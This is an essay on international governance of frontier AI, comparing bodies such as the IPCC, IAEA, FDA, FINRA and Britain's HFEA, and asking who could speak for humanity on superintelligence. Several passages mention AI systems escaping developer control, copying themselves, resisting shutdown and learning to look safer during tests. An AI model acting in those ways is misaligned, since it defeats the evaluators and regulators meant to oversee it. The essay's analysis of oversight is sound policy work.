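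In 2026, the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, proposed a small research institute. Its permanent staff could investigate a question as soon as it arose and run new experiments, while the UN panel can only assess existing research. But governments would have less reason to trust the institute, because a country with no part in choosing the staff could treat the findings as the opinion of a few foreign researchers. The institute would therefore probably be more useful supplying evidence to the UN panel than replacing it.

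Even with faster reports, governments must still decide when to act. The Montreal Protocol shows one way to do this. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. They agreed to start with partial cuts and to review the rules against new evidence at least every four years, beginning in 1990. If the early evidence had been wrong, they could have relaxed the rules with little harm. A government could do something similar for AI. For example, it could limit access to a model's most dangerous biological abilities for a year and decide in advance which findings would end the limit. This approach works less well for superintelligence, because a mistaken decision to allow it might be impossible to reverse.

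### The International AI Safety Report

Before the UN panel, there was an earlier attempt at an IPCC for AI. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a report on the science of AI safety, which Bengio has led from the start. For the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The report covers the abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, a narrower subject than the UN panel's. Like the panel, it makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

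| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | UN bodies and member states | UN General Assembly | Countries at the Bletchley summit |
| Who writes it | Hundreds of scientists per cycle | 40 appointed members | More than 100 experts |
| Governments' power over the text | Approve the summary line by line | None | None, though they nominate advisers |
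| How often | Every six to seven years | Yearly, plus briefs | About yearly, plus updates |

The Safety Report has moved faster than either of the others. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates between them. It has less standing than the UN panel because most of the world's countries had no representative on its advisory panel.

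*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 meeting co-hosted by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Participants saw international discussions converging on the same risks, partly because of the two reports. But the reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are far from independent. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel relies on the Safety Report for several claims, including the evidence dilemma. This doesn't make either report wrong, and it would be odd for the panel to ignore the largest existing review of the subject.

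### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The resolution that created the panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum to hear the panel's findings. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

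Before the meeting, governments, companies, campaigners and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use and develop AI. Most other groups put safety first. This fits the panel's finding about concentration, since a country with no leading AI company may worry more about being left behind than about a dangerous model it could do little to prevent.

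The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they had heard. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds promise for development, if people weigh its benefits against its risks and countries build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit.
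- Protecting human rights, especially children's, matters at every stage of AI's development and use.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The weakness of these points is that hardly anyone would object to them. None of them includes a use of AI that every country should forbid, although Guterres had listed red lines among his four priorities, according to IISD. They also include no test that a model must pass and no body to run one. The Dialogue could not have imposed such a rule anyway, because the resolution makes it a place for discussion. Its next co-chairs are supposed to seek common understandings between governments on priorities, but the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

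In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements. Some participants at the Brookings meeting found the discussion in Geneva abstract, while others thought it had given governments in the global South their first real chance to shape international policy on AI. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that civil society groups and others who met straight afterwards wanted to know how the organisers chose the agenda, and asked for more than symbolic participation. Campaigners have also proposed a citizens' track for the Dialogue.

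Other critics criticised the panel's report itself. McNeil (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's own plans would strengthen the concentration of power that the panel described. The Manushya Foundation, an activist group, wanted the panel to make the ownership and business model of large technology companies its central finding. The panel would struggle to do this while staying out of politics. In Geneva, its co-chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

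*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed criticism, written by five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. They point out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Members have to disclose conflicts of interest, but the report contains no individual declarations. Members who have held senior positions in the industry include Silvio Savarese, as chief scientist at Salesforce, and Wang Jian, as the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of undue influence. They want every member's full declaration published, which would go beyond the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews the forms in confidence. Publishing the declarations would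 take little effort, and it is hard to see a good reason not to.

### How far the climate comparison holds

The IPCC's record suggests what an assessment body can realistically achieve. Its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate treaty of 1992. Since then, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half. Governments accepted the science but disagreed about who should pay. An AI panel could similarly do its job perfectly without getting anyone to slow AI development.

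Climate scientists have had much better access to evidence. Public agencies run most of the weather stations and satellites, and scientists in any country can analyse the records. Companies hold most of the evidence on frontier AI. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but not one that a company uses only internally, and some of the best tests need access to the model's inner workings. The panel could not have reported the weaknesses in encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic found, because it assesses existing research and the companies kept theirs secret. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, but rests many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers or people close to them.

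The Montreal Protocol may be a better model. Its technology panel recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs, because they knew which substitutes worked. The engineers had interests to protect, but so did their competitors, who could contradict them. An AI panel could similarly question engineers from several rival companies, though it would still have trouble checking a claim that suited the whole industry.

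Scientists also had a basic theory of climate change long before the IPCC existed. John Tyndall showed in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the planet would warm if there were more of it. There is no comparable theory of when an AI system will escape human control. Bengio thinks the danger is serious enough to justify prohibiting superintelligence for now, while Yann LeCun attributes recent incidents mainly to poor engineering. The UN panel is supposed to document disagreements as well as consensus. It does this for economics, reporting forecasts that range from almost no growth in productivity to a tenfold increase in output. But it doesn't set out the sceptics' case on loss of control, or grade its findings by confidence as the IPCC does.

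More evidence and discussion may not soon bring together people who are worried about AI and those who are sceptical. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people from each side spend weeks examining each other's arguments. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1%. A panel that averaged the two would report a risk of around 10%, which hardly anyone in either group believed.

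The exercise found some questions whose answers would narrow the gap between the two sides a little. One was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The UN panel could publish a list of such questions with each side's forecasts, and report the answers every year.

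## Powers to steer AI and the institutions they are modelled on

If evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and resist shutdown, the UN panel could report it but could not make any company respond. Making companies respond takes the power to steer AI. From roughly weakest to strongest, a body could set standards, audit companies, inspect them, approve their models, develop AI on behalf of many countries, or halt development. People who propose such powers usually model them on an older institution, and those institutions work under conditions that may not hold for AI.

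### Standards, as in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the minimum rules that let a plane from one country land safely in another. Its council of 36 states adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless most of the 193 member states object, and a state that doesn't want to comply only has to notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO audits governments' safety oversight, but it can't ground a plane or fine an airline. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, national regulators decided whether to ground the model. China did so first, and the United States, where Boeing builds the plane, was among the last.

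National governments also do most of the enforcing. If American officials find that a foreign government falls short of ICAO's standards, that country's airlines can't add flights to the United States. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI organisation that would work in a similar way. It would certify governments rather than companies. Its members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries the chips needed for AI.

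This works in aviation because a plane has to land somewhere, and officials can inspect it there. But an AI company can serve customers over the internet, and once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them. Aviation standards also draw heavily on crash investigations. AI regulators can learn from incidents such as the intrusion into Hugging Face in the same way, but they might not get the chance to learn from a permanent loss of control.

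### A watchdog that the industry pays for

Stockbrokers in the United States fund their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses professionals and monitors the markets for manipulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA, approves its rules, can change them, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

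Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an American standards body for AI on this model. Under his plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, the body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its money. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as frontier AI, whichever country it came from.

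Companies would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough.

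Several technology executives endorsed the idea, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis hoped that the body would be running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Bloomberg soon reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

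FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. A frontier AI body might have half a dozen members, and as long as membership was voluntary, a company that disliked a test could leave and take a large share of the budget with it. A slowdown agreed among so few competitors might also break antitrust law unless the government supervised it closely. That is another reason to give a public agency the final say over the body, as the SEC has over FINRA.

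Another weakness is limited authority. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years, but his fraud was in an investment advice business over which they had no authority. The SEC did have authority over that business and also missed the fraud. A body that reviews models shortly before release could similarly overlook what a company does with a model it keeps for itself. The breach at Hugging Face began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

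### The White House Accord and the evaluator pledges

In September 2026 the US government settled for a much weaker arrangement than FINRA, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executives or other leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as internal controls on models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. President Trump called the Accord morally binding. It created no new legal requirement, though according to its text, laws might eventually make sense.

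CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. A company that misses these deadlines will break its promise to the president, but it won't break the law. Each company also chooses its own auditor, whereas stockbrokers can't choose an alternative to FINRA.

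Some of the same companies had already gone further in September, when Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on what would make this arrangement credible. They want evaluators to control what they publish, to have no other significant business with the company, and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them disagree in public.

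Anthropic has started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell Claude to companies, which seems to conflict with the open letter's condition about other business.

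OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors are a good choice but that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. Nobody outside OpenAI could make the company provide that access.

Evaluators with good access can find out a lot and gain some influence by publishing, but they can't stop a release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators negotiate with the companies they assess, without uniform rules. If they disagree with a company about whether a risk is acceptable, the company's judgement prevails.

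### Inspectors who count

Countries that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors to check the declarations. The inspectors count fuel, weigh and sample material, and leave seals and cameras behind. They work with definite quantities. For example, the IAEA assumes that a country missing 8 kilograms of plutonium could have made a bomb.

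In 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors would have trouble tracking a model's weights the way the IAEA tracks plutonium, because a copy fits on a few disks and stealing the weights leaves the original in place. The best alternative is to track chips, since training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them in data centres that are hard to hide. But chips are also hard to track. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a December hearing at which Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to have counted every chip shipped to one large customer.

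Even if inspectors could measure computing power perfectly, they would have to keep lowering the limit because training keeps getting more efficient, as if the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell every year. Eventually they would be searching many ordinary data centres.

Nuclear inspectors have also missed programmes they weren't allowed to look for. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. Afterwards, the IAEA asked countries to accept a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places. The equivalent for AI would be a right to see models that a company says it isn't using.

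The inspectors report what they found, a board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council decides how to respond. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The treaty recognises only the same five countries as nuclear powers, and they choose which of their sites to open to inspection. An AI agency that let the leading countries do the same would be nearly useless, since the United States and China have most of the computing power.

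### Approval before release

Drug regulation puts the burden of proof on the company. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. If the trials go well, the company applies to sell the drug for a particular use, and the FDA decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

FDA officials make this judgement themselves. In 2020 none of the 11 outside advisers who voted on the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, found it sufficient, but the FDA approved the drug the next year. But others can overrule the officials. In 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, until the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, stopped it. Two years later a federal judge overturned her decision.

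According to Hashim and colleagues, three bills in Congress would each set up a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act is closest to drug law because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has the lightest requirements for developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

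The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, much as the FDA's authority begins before the first patient takes a drug. The evaluators could then catch problems in models that are never sold. The Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research, which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

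| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | The companies and auditors they hire | Only the company |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised proposal | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval |
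| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft shared with Congress | Developers and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

None of the bills is law. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months.

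Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

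Some rules are already binding. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) mentions frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and, if necessary, order a model off the European market.

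A halt would be much harder to obtain under Anthropic's draft bill than under the agency Amodei favoured in July. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to show a judge a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would be difficult to prove such a risk before the harm occurred.

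Amodei's more recent outline, from 30 November, is stricter. It includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

AI models are hard to compare to drugs because a drug has a defined use. The FDA can use a placebo-controlled trial to judge whether a pill lowers blood pressure in adults, but the same AI model might write payroll software, advise a patient and design a protein. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Unlike a pill, a model can also learn to look safer during a trial.

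A regulator could assess only whether a model makes a few disasters more likely, such as a biological attack or the model's escape. That seems feasible, and most of the proposals focus on such dangers. But the FDA weighs benefits against risks for the same group of patients. An AI regulator that considered only disasters would ignore the benefits to someone waiting for a cure. If it weighed those benefits too, it would have to decide how much risk the rest of the world should bear for that person's sake.

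### Britain's fertility regulator

Britain faced a similar question about human embryos. In 1984, six years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock concluded that doctors and scientists should not settle it alone. Parliament followed most of the committee's advice and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began licensing clinics and embryo research in 1991.

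By law, neither the chair nor the deputy chair of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) can be a doctor or work in the field, and people with such backgrounds must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. Ministers appoint every member, including the chair and deputy. Working on embryos without a licence is a crime, and the HFEA can inspect a clinic and suspend its licence. It can't waive the limits Parliament has set, such as the ban on keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

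Mitochondrial donation tested this system. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's part on to her own children, who can't consent to it.

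In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to allow the technique through regulations. The HFEA then convened a scientific panel, which reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that the technique was unsafe but asked for more experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, concluded in 2012 that using the technique would be ethical if the research showed it to be acceptably safe and effective.

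The government also asked the HFEA to consult the public. In 2012 the HFEA held workshops where small groups met twice to learn about and discuss the technique, commissioned a survey of about 1,000 people, and ran open meetings and an online questionnaire. The workshops and the survey leaned in favour, while the more than 1,800 responses to the questionnaire leaned against. People with strong religious or ethical objections had more reason to fill it in. The HFEA advised ministers that there was broad support, provided strict safeguards were in place.

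Parliament made the final decision in February 2015, and parties did not tell their members how to vote. The Commons approved the regulations by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48. The HFEA waited for a further scientific review before it licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. A committee still has to approve each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births. Tests found some of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in three of the babies, at levels doctors thought too low to cause disease.

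Scientists judged the evidence, members of the public helped to judge the values, Parliament decided, and a mostly lay regulator applied the decision to individual cases. The HFEA's advice influenced Parliament but did not bind it, and the people who decided could lose their seats. The government could even have abolished the HFEA, and planned to in 2010, but dropped the idea in 2013 after most people it had consulted objected. The weakest part was probably the consultation, since the HFEA both ran it and interpreted the results. If the HFEA had given more weight to other respondents' answers, it could have reported that the public was opposed.

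A committee could consider each frontier training run in detail because there are only a few a year, although approving users one at a time, as with patients, would be absurd for an AI model with millions of them. In the United States, a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal includes a little of the HFEA's lay element. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies would need a charter, renewed every ten years, and would have to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. As company directors, however, these members could be outvoted and would owe duties to shareholders.

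Britain took seven years to get from the enabling law to the vote. AI developers would not wait that long, and their systems would have changed completely by then. But Parliament set the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory in 1990, when nobody could keep one alive for nearly that long. Researchers came close in 2016, and stopped because of the rule. Societies may be able to do the slow work of reaching a decision in advance for AI too, for example by deciding now whether AI systems may ever design their successors without human approval.

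The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has no power outside the UK. In April 2016, while it was still reviewing the evidence on mitochondrial donation, a boy was born after a New York doctor used a version of the technique in Mexico, which had no law against it. The British decision still mattered because the procedure in Mexico put only one family at risk, whereas a superintelligence built in one country would also put people in other countries at risk.

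### Building AI together

Countries that don't trust each other to stop building the most advanced AI might instead build it together. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model. European governments founded it in 1954 because no single one of them could afford to compete with the United States. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and contributes according to its national income. CERN's scientists publish their results.

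In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be much more powerful than CERN. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything the human mind can. The consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. It would focus on safety, keep its work highly secure and share the benefits among its members.

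CERN never needed such a ban. Particle colliders are expensive and earn no money, so few governments build them. The United States started building a larger one in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. AI attracts rivals because success could be worth trillions. The consortium would therefore need inspectors to find secret projects and a way to punish whoever runs them, so it would face most of the same problems as a body modelled on the IAEA.

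CERN has also effectively judged for humanity whether to accept a risk that its own work could destroy the world, and nobody outside was in a position to overrule it. Before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared the machine would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A small group of physicists, most of them at CERN, reviewed the danger and found none. Opponents went to court in the United States and Europe, but no court stopped the machine.

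The physicists had a very good argument, which was that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic as theirs for billions of years without destroying the Earth. A joint AI laboratory would have no such record to rely on, and its staff would have more to lose from admitting that their project was dangerous. Separating the developer from the regulator would help. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the 1970s, when Congress split the two jobs because they conflicted. The consortium's council would at least represent several governments, but people in countries outside it would share the risk without having a vote.

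### Halting development

A halt needs the least day-to-day technical judgement but the most authority. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a suspension of advanced development until a new Department of AI has set safety requirements. Under their proposal, executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to superintelligence. They would probably have to stop developers well before that point, because no one can be sure in advance what a training run will produce.

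Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a more modest bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, and fine the company up to $20 million a day for refusing. But Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so the department might have had no power over the breach that prompted the bill.

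Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams. Supporters of a treaty accept that one country can't stop alone. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Owners of more than a handful of advanced chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, to keep the limit on training runs effective.

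Whaling is one of the few industries that governments have tried to halt worldwide. In 1982 the member governments of the International Whaling Commission voted by the required three-quarters majority to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. A member that formally objected in time was not bound. Norway objected and still hunts whales. Japan objected, withdrew its objection under American pressure, hunted for years under an exemption for research, and left the commission in 2019.

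Many whale populations have recovered anyway, because a few countries catching a few hundred whales each do limited damage. A ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one capable country stayed outside it. A treaty would therefore need to include the countries with the most chips from the start and give them strong reasons to stay.

The whaling ban was also supposed to be temporary. Governments agreed to review it by 1990 using the best scientific advice. The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee devised a cautious way to set catch limits, and its chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 when the commission failed to adopt it. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never used it to allow commercial whaling. By then several governments opposed whaling on principle, so no evidence about whale numbers would have changed their votes.

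The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires both scientific consensus and public buy-in before a ban on superintelligence is lifted, so its supporters could reasonably keep the ban in place after the scientists were satisfied. But a government that expected this would have less reason to join. Before it gave up the chance to build superintelligence, it would want to know who could lift the ban and whether its own people would have a say.

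## Who could speak for humanity

Suppose Kenya joined a treaty banning superintelligence, and a Kenyan woman sat on the council that could lift the ban. Kenyans might say that she represented them because they had elected her, because they could remove her, because she lived much as they did, or because she did what was best for them. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated these meanings of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and later writers commonly start from her account.

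Someone can easily represent people in some of these four ways but not others. If the president had appointed the council member, she would still serve Kenyans' interests if she negotiated well, even though they had never chosen her. A farmer picked by lot might resemble her neighbours more than any politician does, but they could not vote her out. Pitkin also describes a looser, symbolic kind of representation, which depends only on whether people accept someone as standing for them, so a popular king would represent his subjects in this sense even if he governed badly.

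Removing a representative is also only one way to hold her to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes Jane Mansbridge's distinction between punishing representatives and making them explain themselves. Justices of the US Supreme Court, for example, publish their reasons, though voters can't dismiss them. Mansbridge thinks accountability can rest mostly on explanations if people choose representatives who already share their aims. That would suit a world council, since eight billion people could hardly supervise its members closely, but those people would have to choose the members.

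### Everyone affected

Someone also has to decide which people get to choose. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces one answer to Roman law, which held that what touches all must be approved by all. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form, the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government.

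Dahl called this very likely the best general principle available, but worried about where it led. People who pay more tax could claim more votes because tax decisions affect them more. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts conclusions of this kind. He argues that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. He says "might" because who is actually affected depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can know it beforehand.

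Goodin's rule would be absurd for a hospital's scheduling software. Fung and Gray discuss a version that gives people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, much as a parent-teacher association admits a school's parents and teachers but not the whole neighbourhood. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the general principle to systems that help decide who gets a loan or a university place. With superintelligence, proportional influence comes close to one person, one vote worldwide, because everyone alive has roughly the same to lose from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Influence wouldn't be quite equal, since a dying patient may have more to gain.

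A narrower rule would give people a say in a law only if it binds them. This works well for taxes and speed limits. But if an American law allowed a company to build superintelligence, Kenyans would have no say because the law didn't bind them, even though a disaster would reach them too. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, introduces papers on both sides of this dispute.

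The people affected also include many who can't vote because they don't exist yet. About 130 million people are born each year, so more than a billion people who will be alive in 2036 can't take part in a vote held now. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius suggests "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of future people. If humanity lasted another thousand years at today's birth rate, the guardians would outvote the living by about 16 to one. Arrhenius finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the right choice produces the greatest sum of wellbeing. Many philosophers reject that view, partly because it can favour a vast population with lives barely worth living over a smaller and happier one, and a rule about who votes would be a strange way to settle their disagreement.

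In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö avoids the problem by arguing that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. A well-known puzzle gives this some support. Large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. Someone who would otherwise never have existed can hardly complain of being worse off. But the same reasoning would excuse burying nuclear waste in a container that will leak in 300 years, which suggests that the reasoning is flawed.

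Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and makes recommendations to them. The bodies must respond, but the commissioner can't overrule them. A world council could have a similar commissioner, although living people would still choose that person and guess what future people will want.

### The candidates

Most of the candidates to speak for humanity would leave out far more people than they include.

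| Candidate | Source of its position | Whom it leaves out | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Elections in some countries, force or inheritance in others | Foreigners, and often minorities at home | Voters, where elections are fair |
| Scientific experts | Appointment | People without the relevant training | Whoever appointed them |
| People chosen by lot | A lottery | Those who decline, and small groups the lottery misses | Usually only the organisers |
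| Users of AI products | Having an account | Everyone who doesn't use AI | The company, by closing accounts |
| Civil society groups | Their members or founders | People nobody has organised | Members in some groups, trustees or donors in others |
| Company boards and trusts | The company's own rules | Nearly everyone outside the company | Shareholders, other directors or trustees |
| Simulated people | Whoever runs the model | People the model imitates badly | Whoever runs the model |

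Governments have the strongest claim, because many have won elections and only they can turn a judgement into law. But the UN General Assembly gives each member state one vote, so Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. The 97 least populous member states make up a bare majority of the Assembly and contain less than 5% of the world's people. If votes were proportional to population, India and China would together hold more than a third, and China's government has never faced a competitive national election.

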